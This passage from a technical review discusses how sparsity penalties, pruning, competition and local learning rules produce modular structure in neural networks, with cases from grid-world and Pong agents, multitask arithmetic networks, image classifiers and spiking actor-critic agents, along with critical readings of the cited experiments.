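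The shared input limits how independent the modules are. Suppose the red key is at (2, 1) relative to the agent and the blue key is at (−1, −3). The target is red, but a fault makes the up/down module respond as if the target were blue. The agent heads for (2, −3), where there is no key. Each module's output is correct for one of the keys, so someone who audited the modules separately could miss the fault. They would also have to check that both modules select the same key for each target input.

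### A much smaller loss of return

When modules appear in the key task, the mean return falls by only 0.8%, and the method removes 89% of the parameters. In both revised obstacle tasks, the mean return falls by more than 11%. This difference fits the idea that the penalty mainly damages obstacle avoidance, because a wrong key in the agent's path is at worst a stationary obstacle, which is much easier to go around than three moving balls. But the tasks may differ in other ways that matter, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

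### An action with no connections

Soligo and colleagues found a second structure in the key task, in which the output for one action loses all its connections. The agent can still choose that action because it picks the action with the highest output value, and the disconnected output's fixed value is the highest whenever the other three are low enough.

In the following example, the "left" output has no connections and a fixed value of 0. Each of the other outputs is 3 when its move would bring the agent closer to the target and −3 otherwise.

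| Position of the target | Up | Down | Right | Left | Chance of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and to the left | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 5% |
| Directly to the left | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 87% |
| Directly to the right | −3 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 5% |

This agent's network has no connections to the "left" action, but the agent can still reach a key above and to its left. It almost always goes up until it is in the key's row, then goes left because the other actions have low scores.

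Someone reading the diagram might well conclude that the agent never goes left, or does so at random. The missing connections also make the two axes less independent, because the agent now goes left only when the values for "up" and "down" are low. A detection algorithm also has no basis for assigning a neuron without connections to a module, so an intervention on the left/right module might miss that neuron.

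### Disabling modules under strong and weak penalties

Soligo and colleagues disabled modules in key networks trained with different penalty strengths, again by setting their parameters to a large negative value.

| Penalty | Axis of the disabled module | Share of moves along that axis before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Vertical | 51.0% | 2.4% |
| Weak | Horizontal | 49.9% | 28.0% |

Under the strong penalty, the intervention removes about 95% of the vertical moves. Under the weak penalty, disabling the second module removes only 44% of the horizontal moves. As in the obstacle tasks, if a module contains the output neurons for its own axis, disabling it directly causes some of the drop. The result under the weak penalty is therefore more informative, because more than half of the horizontal moves remained after an intervention that tends to suppress them.

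One explanation is that neurons outside the module still raise the values for "left" and "right". Another is that the module contains only one of the two outputs, in which case most of the remaining 28.0% should be moves in a single direction, which would be easy to check. Either way, the module the algorithm found under the weak penalty is only part of what controls horizontal movement.

The sign-reversal intervention raises a different problem. Some of the networks then fail on about 1% of steps, which could look like a small number of mistakes but, as in the obstacle tasks, is also what the 100-step time limit alone would produce. Going to the wrong key would produce a much higher rate, because on a small grid the trip takes only a few steps. Suppose no episode succeeds, a share w of them end at a wrong key after four steps, and the rest run out of time. The failure rate per step is

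$$f = \frac{1}{4w + 100(1-w)}$$

This gives a rate of 25% if every episode ends at a wrong key, 1.9% if half do, and 1.2% if a fifth do. So when nearly all the other steps end in neither success nor failure, a rate close to 1% suggests the agent is mostly wandering rather than choosing the wrong key.

An experimenter could test how the agent chooses by changing the target input to only one module and leaving the weights alone. In the earlier example with the two keys, switching the up/down module's target from red to blue should send the agent to the empty cell at (2, −3). If the agent went somewhere else, the modules would not be working as the diagram suggests.

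### One module for Pong

A Pong paddle moves along only one axis, and the network forms a single module. This suits the task, since "up" and "down" both depend on whether the ball is above or below the paddle. The network of Soligo and colleagues gets a perfect score with 37 of its 435 parameters left. Its diagram is small enough for a reader to see that the policy relies on the opponent's position.

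Soligo and colleagues had seen the same reliance in a preliminary experiment, which used one random seed and no pruning or fine-tuning, and produced average scores of only 3 to 6. The network received the coordinates of both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. They reported that it learned to ignore the ball's velocity, the horizontal position of its own paddle and the "stay" action, but used both coordinates of the opponent's paddle.

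Paddles don't move sideways, so the horizontal coordinate never changes, and a weight on it can only act as an extra bias. The vertical coordinate is the concern, because the opponent in this version of Pong simply follows the ball.

### Watching the opponent instead of the ball

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues had already found this flaw in the Atari version of the game, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). They built agents that choose actions with a decision tree, using quantities a person can understand, such as the distance between two objects. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

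The Atari opponent also follows the ball, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 0.996, so an agent can return the ball very well by lining up its paddle with the opponent's.

Delfosse and colleagues checked this by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the decision-tree agents and ordinary image-based agents fell to about the level of random play. However, a missing paddle is also an unfamiliar input for the network, which alone might reduce performance somewhat.

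A later test avoids this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) kept the opponent visible but made it stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This should make the game easier, and people who had practised ordinary Pong did score higher. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game goes to 21. Agents trained with PPO fell from 18 to −15. Those trained with four other methods scored between 5 and 20 in ordinary Pong, and between −13 and −18 in the changed game. Agents trained with a sixth method, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. So training on Pong doesn't always produce the shortcut, or at least not to the same degree.

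Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision, had given no warning. Delfosse and colleagues found that the maps marked both paddles and the ball, as one would expect for a sensible player. A network diagram could mislead in the same way if the reader only checked which inputs had connections. The relative weights matter too. Suppose that a policy's preference for "up" over "down" is

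$$z_{\text{up}} - z_{\text{down}} = a\,(y_{\text{ball}} - y_{\text{own}}) + b\,(y_{\text{opp}} - y_{\text{own}})$$

where the three heights are those of the ball, the agent's own paddle and the opponent's paddle. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, a ball and an opponent that are both 5 units above the agent's paddle give a value of 5, so the agent goes up. If the opponent has stopped 5 units below instead, the value is −3, and the agent moves away from the ball. With the two weights exchanged, the value is 3 and the agent still goes up. An importance map could mark the same three objects for both policies. In a network with 37 parameters, a person can work out the difference.

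An agent could legitimately use the opponent's position, for instance to aim the ball past it. The connection is a good reason to suspect that the agent depends on a shortcut, but showing that it does therefore requires a test with a different opponent.

### Retraining without the opponent

Soligo and colleagues responded by retraining the agent without the opponent's position as an input. Cutting the connections in the finished network would probably work less well, because the remaining weights were trained with that input present.

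Delfosse and colleagues had also removed the opponent from their agents' inputs. The agents then scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. They had other guidance too, including the removal of further inputs, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the opponent's position, but they do show that an agent can play well without it. Delfosse and colleagues explain that steep shots are hard for the opponent to catch wherever it is.

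The remedy is easy when the observation is a list of coordinates, but someone first has to suspect the right coordinate. Using coordinates does not prevent the mistake, because, as *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out, describing a scene as objects leaves the correlation between the opponent and the ball intact.

A connection cost might even make the shortcut more likely. If two inputs are almost interchangeable during training, using only one of them saves connections, and nothing in the penalty makes the ball more likely to be the one kept. The logarithm in the revised penalty adds to this, because one large weight incurs a smaller penalty than two half-sized ones. Testing agents trained with and without the penalty against a stationary opponent would show whether this happens.

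Such tests have become fast to run. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors. It can also give agents object coordinates as observations, and it provides a simple way to change the rules. The Pong variants include opponents that stand still or move at random. With coordinates as input, a PPO agent can train for 100 million steps in under 17 minutes. PPO agents that had learned the original games tended to do worse on the modified ones.

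### What sparsity does without modules

The Pong network's reliance on the opponent was visible because sparsity left few enough connections to follow. Modularity cannot have helped anyone find this flaw, since the network has only one module.

Pruning can also remove most of a network's weights, without using distances or modules. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) trained agents, removed the 20% of weights with the smallest absolute values, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. Eleven rounds leave 8.6% of the weights, about the same share as in the Pong network.

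One agent collected coins on a grid while avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies. Its network had 1,200 inputs, and pruning disconnected many of them completely. Every disconnected input for enemy positions represented a cell that the enemies could never enter. A new, unpruned network that received only the remaining inputs learned as quickly as one that received all 1,200. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, pruning kept information about an enemy bullet only when the bullet was one step away from hitting the agent.

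Vischer and colleagues also found a limit to reading policies this way. Layers with different numbers of inputs can start with weights of different typical sizes, so pruning the whole network with one threshold can remove more weights from some layers than from others, regardless of what the task needs. In control tasks with few inputs, irrelevant inputs could stay connected until the researchers rescaled the starting weights.

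In the key task, by contrast, the modules provide information that pruning does not. Pruning shows that the target input matters, but to disable left and right while leaving up and down intact, an experimenter also needs to know which hidden neurons belong to which axis.

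## Multitask networks that form modules without distances

In the grid policies, weighting the penalty by distance made the modules more isolated and made them match the patterns of activity more closely. However, Clune and colleagues had produced modules in the retina task by penalising only the number of connections. In three recent studies, researchers tried to produce modules without penalising long connections more than short ones. None of them trained an agent, but their results help to show when sparsity is enough.

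### One network for five rules

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to apply five arithmetic rules at once. The input is a pair of seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and the rules are a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each rule has its own seven output neurons, which give the last seven binary digits of the answer. The only pressure towards modules was an L1 penalty on the weights.

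Shi and colleagues measure how much a weight affects each rule by setting only that weight to zero and computing the mean squared change in the rule's outputs. They repeat this for all 194,700 weights. For each rule, they select the quarter of the weights in each layer that have the largest effect, then exclude any that have practically no effect. A weight can belong to the sets of several rules.

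The specialisation score M measures how far a weight's effect is concentrated on one rule. Let p<sub>r</sub> be the share of the weight's total effect that falls on rule r, after adjusting for the size of each rule's outputs and counting only the rules whose sets include the weight. Then

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - \frac{1}{5}}{1 - \frac{1}{5}}$$

and M is the average of z over a layer's weights, with each weight counting in proportion to its total effect. A weight that affects only one rule has a z of 1, one that affects two rules equally has 0.375, and one that affects all five equally has 0.

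Without a penalty, the median M over 30 networks was 0.277 for the deepest block, the weights leading into the third hidden layer. At a penalty strength of 5, it was 0.883, about the M of a weight with 95% of its effect on one rule and 5% on another. Doubling the strength to 10 gave 0.874. (The published strengths are five times the λ in the training loss.) At strength 5, the median had reached only 0.516 after 1,000 of the 5,000 passes through the training data.

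The first block, which leads from the inputs to the first hidden layer, reached a median of 0.278 without a penalty and stayed only weakly specialised with one, probably because the rules need the same inputs. Four of the five rules use a, and four use b, much as both modules in the key task need the input that identifies the target. The penalty was not too weak in this block, because it averages over the weights in each block and so pulls about 21 times as strongly on each of the first block's 4,200 weights as on each of the third block's 90,000.

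Some of the rise in the deepest block may result directly from sparsity. If the penalty leaves a neuron in the third hidden layer with a connection to only one output, every weight leading into that neuron can affect only one rule, so its z is 1. This would happen even if the surviving connections were chosen at random. Shuffling the trained networks' output weights and recalculating M would show how much of the score depends on which connections survive.

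### Keeping one rule's weights

Shi and colleagues then kept one rule's set of weights and removed the rest. In networks trained at strength 5, accuracy on that rule stayed close to the full network's, while accuracy on the other rules fell.

The drop in performance on the other rules would happen in any network, so it is not evidence of separate parts. A weight leading to one of the outputs for ab cannot affect the outputs for a + b, so the set of weights kept for a + b never includes it. Keeping only that set therefore disconnects the outputs of all the other rules, which then give the same answer to every input. The grid experiments had a similar problem when a disabled module included output neurons.

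These fixed answers still score fairly well because accuracy is the share of correct binary digits. The second-lowest digit of a square, for example, is always 0. A stricter test would keep all the output weights and remove only the hidden weights outside the set. If the other rules still failed, they must depend on some of the removed weights.

The high accuracy on the chosen rule is more informative because it shows that a small share of the weights is enough for that rule. But Shi and colleagues measured this accuracy on the same examples they used to choose the weights, so it may be somewhat too high.

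The form of the penalty also mattered. L0.5 adds up the square roots of the absolute weights, so two weights of 0.5 have a penalty of 1.41 and a single weight of 1 has a penalty of 1. Like the logarithm in the policy penalty, it favours a few large weights rather than many small ones. At strength 5, L0.5 and L1 produced small sets that preserved their rules, with strong specialisation in the deeper blocks. L2 produced much larger sets that preserved the rules less well, and specialisation in those blocks was lower. This is consistent with L2 not bringing weights to zero, but the three penalties were not equally strong. A weight of 0.1 adds 0.32 to the L0.5 penalty, 0.1 to L1 and 0.01 to L2.

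### Recombining the parts

The rule a(a + b) can also be computed from the simpler rules, so Shi and colleagues tested whether the extracted parts could compute it together without retraining. In one version, the addition part computes a + b and the multiplication part multiplies the result by a. For a = 5 and b = 3, this gives 8 and then 40. In the other version, the squaring and multiplication parts compute 25 and 15, and the addition part adds them. Keeping only the last seven digits at each step causes no errors, because higher digits never affect the last seven digits of a sum or product.

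At strengths 5 and 10, both versions matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on a(a + b). But recombination also worked without a penalty, using much larger parts. This is expected because each part is a separate copy of the network with some weights removed, and one copy's output becomes another's input. Two complete copies could be connected in the same way. The test shows that the parts still compute their rules after losing most of their weights, but not that they could work independently inside one network.

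### Sets of weights and groups of neurons

Unlike a structural module, a rule's set consists of weights, not neurons, and may overlap with other sets. Two rules can use the same neuron through different weights, as Csordás and colleagues pointed out. The sets can be highly selective even in a network with no clear boundaries, because the connections between them don't have to be weak. A diagram of the network might not show the sets, and disabling every neuron that one set uses could damage several rules.

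The method also needs a list of functions. This is easy to write when each rule has its own outputs, but a policy network has no such list. For the grid agents, an experimenter could treat the difference between the "left" and "right" outputs as one function and the difference between "up" and "down" as another, then silence each weight and calculate M. Doing this for policies trained with and without distances would compare them more directly than isolation does, because it measures how each weight affects the agent's preferences.

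### Noise that grows with activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each with its own input. Because a biological neuron's firing varies more when it fires faster, they added random noise to the activations during training, with variance proportional to |h|<sup>α</sup>, where h is the neuron's activation. They used neither distances nor a penalty designed to make weights sparse.

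With α = 0, every neuron gets the same amount of noise. With α = 2 and the noise strength of 0.1 used in the main experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for an activation of 1 and 0.5 for an activation of 5. The networks formed four modules when α was 1 or 2, but none when it was 0.

To count the modules, Qian and colleagues compare the incoming weights of every pair of neurons in a layer. If S holds these similarities and D the total similarity of each neuron to all neurons in the layer, including itself, the matrix

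$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group. Suppose two neurons receive only the first input and two others only the second. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 1 and 1, so there are two groups. In the networks with four modules, four eigenvalues were close to 0 and the rest were much closer to 1.

The noise can be replaced by an ordinary penalty. When a noisy activation h passes through a weight w, it adds an expected squared error proportional to w²|h|<sup>α</sup> at the next neuron. For α = 0 this is just w², the L2 penalty, which also failed to produce modules. For α = 2, the penalty is

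$$\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij}^{l}\right)^2\left(h_j^{l}\right)^2$$

where h<sub>j</sub> is the activation of the neuron that sends the signal. A large weight therefore adds little if it comes from a quiet neuron. Training with this penalty and no noise also produced four modules.

The activation function also mattered. In a linear network, which has no activation function, mixing the inputs can incur the same penalty as keeping them apart. Suppose two neurons carry the values 3 and 1 and pass them on with weights of 1. The penalty on these connections is 9 + 1 = 10. If the neurons instead carry the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, their squared activations are 8 and 2, and the penalty for recovering both values is again 10. Qian and colleagues found no modules in a linear network, even with α = 2.

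In the test most relevant to policies, Qian and colleagues mixed two of the four inputs by rotating them 45 degrees, which replaces them with a scaled sum and difference. The first layer of weights then had three modules, one of which undid the mixing, and later layers had four. When the target instead mixed two of the functions' results, the network kept four modules until its last layer. A grid agent that received the sum and difference of its coordinates would face much the same problem, so its policy network might split horizontal from vertical movement even without receiving each coordinate separately.

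This flexibility requires a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on some input, the network needs examples that lie close together in every dimension. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as Dm<sup>D</sup> for D functions, where m is the number needed for one. If m is 10, four functions need about 40,000 examples. In their experiments, the number of examples needed before the measured separation appeared also grew exponentially.

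Qian and colleagues also report that L1 made a simple linear network sparse but not modular, which seems to contradict the five-rule results. The network had to copy four inputs through 32 hidden neurons. Copying each input through its own neuron gives an L1 penalty of 8, while mixing all four equally across four neurons gives 16, so L1 should discourage mixing here too. The results may differ partly because the studies define modules differently. The eigenvalue test checks for groups among all the neurons in a layer, and Qian and colleagues found that it became unstable in deeper networks when L1 removed too many connections. So a sparse network could keep its functions separate and still fail the test.

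### Groups that compete for each image

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, fix the number of groups before training and use competition to determine what each group does. In their main experiment, they divide one 512-neuron layer of an image classifier into four groups. The neurons and the group centres have fixed places on a ring. Training adjusts the width of each group, but the total width is fixed, so one group can grow only if others shrink. Distances on the ring determine which neurons belong to a group, but the loss does not penalise long connections. For each image, only the group with the strongest activity stays on.

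On its own, this rule could send every image to the same group. The training loss therefore includes a term

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q_i) - H(\bar q)$$

where B is the number of images in a batch, q<sub>i</sub> gives the preference of image i for each group, q̄ is the average preference over the batch, and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread. If each image strongly prefers one group and the groups get equal shares of the images, the term is 0 − ln 4, or about −1.39. If all the images prefer the same group, or if none has a preference, it is 0. The term does not use the images' labels.

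Mutual information measures how much an image's class reveals about which group responds most. With four groups, its maximum is also about 1.39. The clustered network in the table comes from an earlier method that penalises weights between preset groups.

| Training | Accuracy, ImageNet-100 | Mutual information, ImageNet-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Mutual information, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
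| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 | 47.76% | 0.114 |
| Clustered weights | 57.67% | 0.049 | 49.00% | 0.139 |
| Competition | 57.84% | 0.649 | 48.94% | 0.493 |

Rossigneux and Haroun's results give little support to the claim in their introduction that enforcing modular weights damages accuracy. Clustering the weights lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on ImageNet-100, almost the same as competition did, and on CIFAR-100 both methods scored slightly above ordinary training, within the margin of error. The methods differed mainly in specialisation. Clustering left the groups almost unrelated to the image classes, another case in which modular structure did not bring modular function.

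To test whether the groups matter for their classes, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group it activated most often and then disabled one group at a time. In the second fully connected layer, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on a group's own classes and by 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0. But arbitrary blocks of neurons in an ordinary network had a gap of 10.6, so this result is little evidence that competition produced causal specialisation. The evidence is better in the third layer, where the gap was 18.2, compared with about 6.8 for the ordinary network. These figures come from a single random seed.

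A control experiment kept the competition term but left all the groups on during training. The groups still came to respond most strongly to different classes, but they worked poorly when only one was active. Neurons can therefore have distinctive activity and still depend on the rest of the network. For the same reason, correlation alignment in policy networks does not by itself show that modules can work independently.

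In one run, dividing the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 57.2%, while dividing the second or third did not. The five-rule networks also specialised mainly in their later layers, and the grid policies split there first. Early layers seem hardest to divide because several functions need the same information.

This kind of competition would need changes to suit the grid policies. An agent with a goal above and to the right needs its horizontal and vertical modules at the same time, but the rule allows only one group to be active. Unchanged, the rule would be more likely to produce groups for different situations, such as one for goals on the left and another for goals on the right.

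### Sparsity in reinforcement-learning agents

Sparsity does not have to make an agent perform worse, whether or not it helps modules form. In *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on several grid-world tasks at once. They compared dense networks with gradual pruning, which removes more and more small weights during training, and with rewiring, which regularly replaces some connections while keeping their number fixed. The table shows the average return on a set of five tasks, as a share of the maximum.

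| Network | Dense | Gradual pruning | Rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network shared by all tasks | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Several subnetworks, or "experts" | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Experts trained to represent different features | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Only the gains for the shared network are clearly larger than the uncertainty. Networks already designed to keep their experts distinct gained almost nothing from pruning, and rewiring tended to make them worse. Todorov and colleagues also trained agents on ten robot-arm tasks with a different algorithm. Pruning only the actor raised the success rate from 73% to 81%, while pruning both the actor and the critic gave 75%. This supports Soligo and colleagues' decision to leave the critic alone.

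Todorov and colleagues measured inactive neurons and the diversity of the networks' representations, but not modules, so their results do not show that sparsity divided the tasks among separate parts of the networks. They do suggest that having fewer connections did not make the grid policies' lower returns inevitable.

In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) found sparse activity without any penalty or pruning. Norton trained PPO agents on Atari games but left the image-processing layers at their random starting values. In Pong, three such agents used only 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 neurons in the next layer, and scored 14.1, 18.4 and 18.7 out of 21. Agents with trainable image layers used nearly all 64. The agent with the fewest active neurons scored lowest, possibly because its random features held too little useful information,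 but three agents are too few to tell.

This is a different kind of sparsity from that in Soligo and colleagues' policy networks. Each active neuron still has 3,136 incoming weights, so even five of them have far more connections than a person could trace. Removing all the active neurons reduced play to the level of random actions, but that would happen in almost any network, because the later layers would receive practically no information about the game. Norton did not test for modules.

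Norton examined each neuron in an agent that had only three active ones. Two varied with the agent's choice of action. The third barely did, but it was related to the critic's estimate of future return, so Norton describes it as encoding value. Removing it lowered the score from 19.4 to 7.4. A trained agent does not use the critic's estimate to choose its moves, so the policy must also have relied on this neuron, probably in combination with the other two, and the neuron's correlations alone would have been misleading about its role.

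## Spiking agents with a group of neurons for each action

Rossigneux and Haroun fixed the number of groups and let competition determine what each one did. In *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) fix both the number of groups and their roles in advance. Their agents have a controller group that receives the observation, one group for each action and, in some versions, latent groups meant to carry internal state. The paper calls this design a community recurrent spiking neural network. Unlike the multitask networks, these agents learn from reward.

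### Spikes and local learning

A spiking neuron adds up incoming pulses in a voltage that leaks away between them. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and resets. Firing is all or nothing, so gradient descent has no slope to follow without an approximation. A local learning rule instead changes a connection using only signals available near it, as Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026) explain in *NeuroTrain*. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, a connection from neuron A to neuron B typically gets stronger when A fires just before B, and weaker when A fires just after.

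Timing alone cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one. Each connection therefore keeps a fading trace of recent paired firing, and a signal about reward then turns that trace into a weight change. Chung and Kozma (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-modulated TD-STDP*, use the critic's prediction error as the signal:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount, and V is the critic's estimate of future return, taken before and after the step. If the estimate is 10 both times, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, then δ is 0.9. A positive δ means the step went better than expected, so the connections behind the chosen action get stronger.

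Chung and Kozma gave each action its own group of neurons, and their agent chose between actions according to the groups' firing rates. The chosen action's group received credit, while the other groups' weights moved in the opposite direction. Without this feedback, the agent never learned to balance a pole for even one second. Their actor was feed-forward, so there were no connections between the groups. Ramavarapu and colleagues add recurrent connections, so they must decide how far to keep the groups apart.

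### A walker that stays in one group

Their measure of separation is the map equation. Rosvall, Axelsson and Bergstrom (2009), in *The map equation*, imagine someone who wanders at random along a network's links and reports each step in binary code. If the network has dense regions, the walker tends to stay in one for a long time. Each region can then reuse the same short names for its nodes, with an extra codeword whenever the walker crosses into another region. *Encoding dynamics for multiscale community detection* (2011) compares this to cities reusing street names. In a 25-node example, Rosvall and colleagues needed 314 bits to describe a 71-step walk with one list of names, and 243 bits with four regional lists.

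The map equation gives the shortest possible average description of one step:

$$L = q\,H(Q) + \sum_i p_i\,H(P_i)$$

where q is the chance that a step changes groups, H(Q) is the average number of bits needed to name the new group, p<sub>i</sub> is how often the code uses group i's list, and H(P<sub>i</sub>) is the average length of a codeword in that list.

In the earlier example of two triangles joined by a bridge, L is 2.56 bits if all six nodes form one group and 2.32 bits if each triangle is a group. Reducing the bridge's weight from 1 to 0.1 lowers the two-group value to 1.72 bits, because the walker crosses it less often.

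Rosvall and colleagues search a fixed network for the groups that give the shortest description. Ramavarapu and colleagues instead fix the groups and change the weights until those groups describe the network's activity well. A spike of neuron i shortly after a spike of neuron j counts as a step of the walk from j to i.

### Three terms in one rule

Their learning rule, Map-STDP, changes the weight from neuron j to neuron i by

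$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\delta\,e_{ij} - \lambda M_j\,(o_{ij} - \bar e_j)\,c_{ij} - \epsilon\,(d_j - 1)\,\frac{\pi_j w_{ij}}{d_j}$$

The first term trains the network on the task by multiplying the prediction error δ by the connection's trace e<sub>ij</sub>. The last term, in which π<sub>j</sub> is the neuron's share of all spikes, keeps the neuron's total outgoing weight d<sub>j</sub> close to 1. The factors η and ε set the strength of these two terms.

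The middle term separates the groups. In it, o<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if neuron i is outside j's group and 0 if it is inside, ē<sub>j</sub> is the share of j's observed steps that leave the group, and c<sub>ij</sub> estimates how many extra spikes j causes in i. Suppose 20% of j's steps leave its group, and λM<sub>j</sub>c<sub>ij</sub> is 0.1 for two of its connections, one leaving the group and one staying inside. The connection that leaves loses 0.08, and the one that stays gains 0.02. For neurons that inhibit others, these changes go in the opposite direction.

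M<sub>j</sub> is the number of bits that a small increase in leaked activity would add to the description, per unit of increase. For the two triangles, it is 4 with the full bridge and about 7 with the weakened one. It rises as leaks become rarer because rarer events get longer codewords.

Applied everywhere, this term would also cut the controller off from the actions. Ramavarapu and colleagues therefore exempt the controller's outgoing connections.

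A distance penalty doesn't require neurons to be assigned to groups in advance, but someone then has to find out which modules formed and what they do. Map-STDP requires those assignments, but not neuron positions or connection lengths. It also depends on activity, so a strong connection from a neuron that rarely fires leaks little.

### Three degrees of separation

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* gives one point per time step, up to 500, and sets the threshold for success at 475.

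Ramavarapu and colleagues compared three kinds of separation, using 20 random seeds for each. Under partial separation, neurons in different groups had a 5% chance of being connected at the start, compared with 50% for neurons in the same group, and training left out the middle term. Learned separation added that term. Complete separation had no connections between groups from the start, except those from the controller. The table gives the mean return over all 1,500 training episodes.

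| Neuron model | Learned | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching (voltage resets every step) | 204 | 117 | 201 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 168 | 103 | 196 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 276 | 194 | 271 |
| Flow (no spikes) | 357 | 336 | 388 |

Learned separation beat partial separation by 65 to 87 points in the three spiking models. In the flow model, which calculates how activity spreads without simulating spikes, the gain was only 21 points and could easily be due to chance.

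However, learned separation never clearly beat complete separation, and with quadratic neurons it did significantly worse. An engineer who already knows the groups and wants them separate can leave out the connections between them. The rule is more interesting as a model of how a brain might separate groups by local means, or for tasks where some connections between groups turn out to be useful.

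The spiking agents also played poorly. Only three of the 180 spiking runs reached an average score of 475 over 100 episodes, and all three had complete separation. Chung and Kozma's feed-forward agents took about 170 episodes on average to reach a perfect score over 100 episodes in a row.

### Recurrent groups in a stronger agent

Ramavarapu and colleagues then put recurrent action groups, but no latent groups, into Chung and Kozma's actor-critic. The new actor picks an action by a race between the groups' spike counts. They tested it on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-link arm. According to the Farama Foundation, it loses a point for every step before the free end reaches the target height. In LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft, and a score of 200 counts as success.

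On CartPole, the recurrent actors improved on the feed-forward one by 25 to 45 points. All 60 finished recurrent networks scored the maximum of 500, so the gain probably reflects faster learning. On LunarLander, the return at the end of training rose by 36 to 41 points. On Acrobot, the race by itself made the feed-forward actor worse, and recurrent groups brought performance back to about the original level, with complete separation helping most.

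On LunarLander, the three kinds of separation performed similarly, although they produced very different networks. The next table shows how much of the recurrent weight lay inside the groups in networks trained without the middle term. The last column gives the share expected if connections did not depend on the groups.

| Task | Start of training | End of training | If connections ignored the groups |
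|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 91% | 100% | 49% |
| Acrobot | 83% | 62% | 32% |
| LunarLander | 77% | 31% | 24% |

On CartPole, training on reward alone removed the connections between groups within about 200 episodes. On LunarLander, it left the groups barely distinct. Ramavarapu and colleagues call the final LunarLander network less modular than chance, but they compared it with the starting network, which was modular by design. Since the final network played about as well as the networks with separate groups, the gain on LunarLander seems to come from the recurrent connections rather than from keeping the groups apart.

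Ramavarapu and colleagues don't know why the groups dissolved. One possible cause is the length of training, which was 10,000 episodes on LunarLander and 400 on CartPole. Another is that some actions in LunarLander benefit from links between their groups. The middle term applies the same penalty to activity leaving a group, whichever group it enters, so it cannot keep a useful link while removing the rest.

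### How much connection between groups

To look for the best amount of connection, the researchers varied the chance of a link between groups from 0 to 0.5. At 0.5, the groups no longer differ from their surroundings. They tested seven values, each with and without the middle term.

| Task | Best chance of a link between groups | Middle term |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0 | Off |
| Acrobot | 0 | On |
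| LunarLander | 0.025 | On |

Performance mostly fell as links between groups became more common, but it often rose again along the way. With 14 combinations per task, which one performed best may be partly luck. The value 0.025 is also very close to 0.

The number of connections changed with the separation. On CartPole, a neuron in the actor starts with about 10 recurrent connections when the chance is 0 and about 20 when it is 0.5, so some of the decline could come from having more connections to train. Removing links inside the groups as links between them were added would have kept the total constant.

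### What the latent groups did

The first CartPole agents had two latent groups between a controller of 36 neurons and two action groups of 16 neurons each. To find out what the latent groups contributed, Ramavarapu and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which they made three kinds of cut to all 240 trained models (four neuron models, three kinds of separation and 20 seeds). Each model played 50 episodes intact and 50 after each cut, with learning switched off and the same random numbers.

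One test cut only the latent groups' outgoing connections, which should have lowered the return if these groups passed on anything useful. With complete separation the return did not change, because those latent groups have, by design, no connections to the actions. With learned separation, it barely changed for the two integrate-and-fire models. In some networks the cut raised the return, by 47 points for the branching model with learned separation and 38 for the leaky model with partial separation. In the flow model with learned separation, cutting off one latent group lowered the return by 77 or 117 points, depending on the group, but cutting off both lowered it by only 3. The two groups' outputs had probably been cancelling each other.

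The other cuts did much more damage. The table gives the median change in return.

| Neuron model | Separation | Latent groups removed entirely | Direct controller-to-action routes cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Learned | −206 | −455 |
| Flow | Partial | −287 | −418 |
| Flow | Complete | −254 | −478 |
| Branching | Learned | −118 | −167 |
| Branching | Partial | −65 | −105 |
| Branching | Complete | −41 | −137 |
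| Quadratic | Learned | −31 | −140 |
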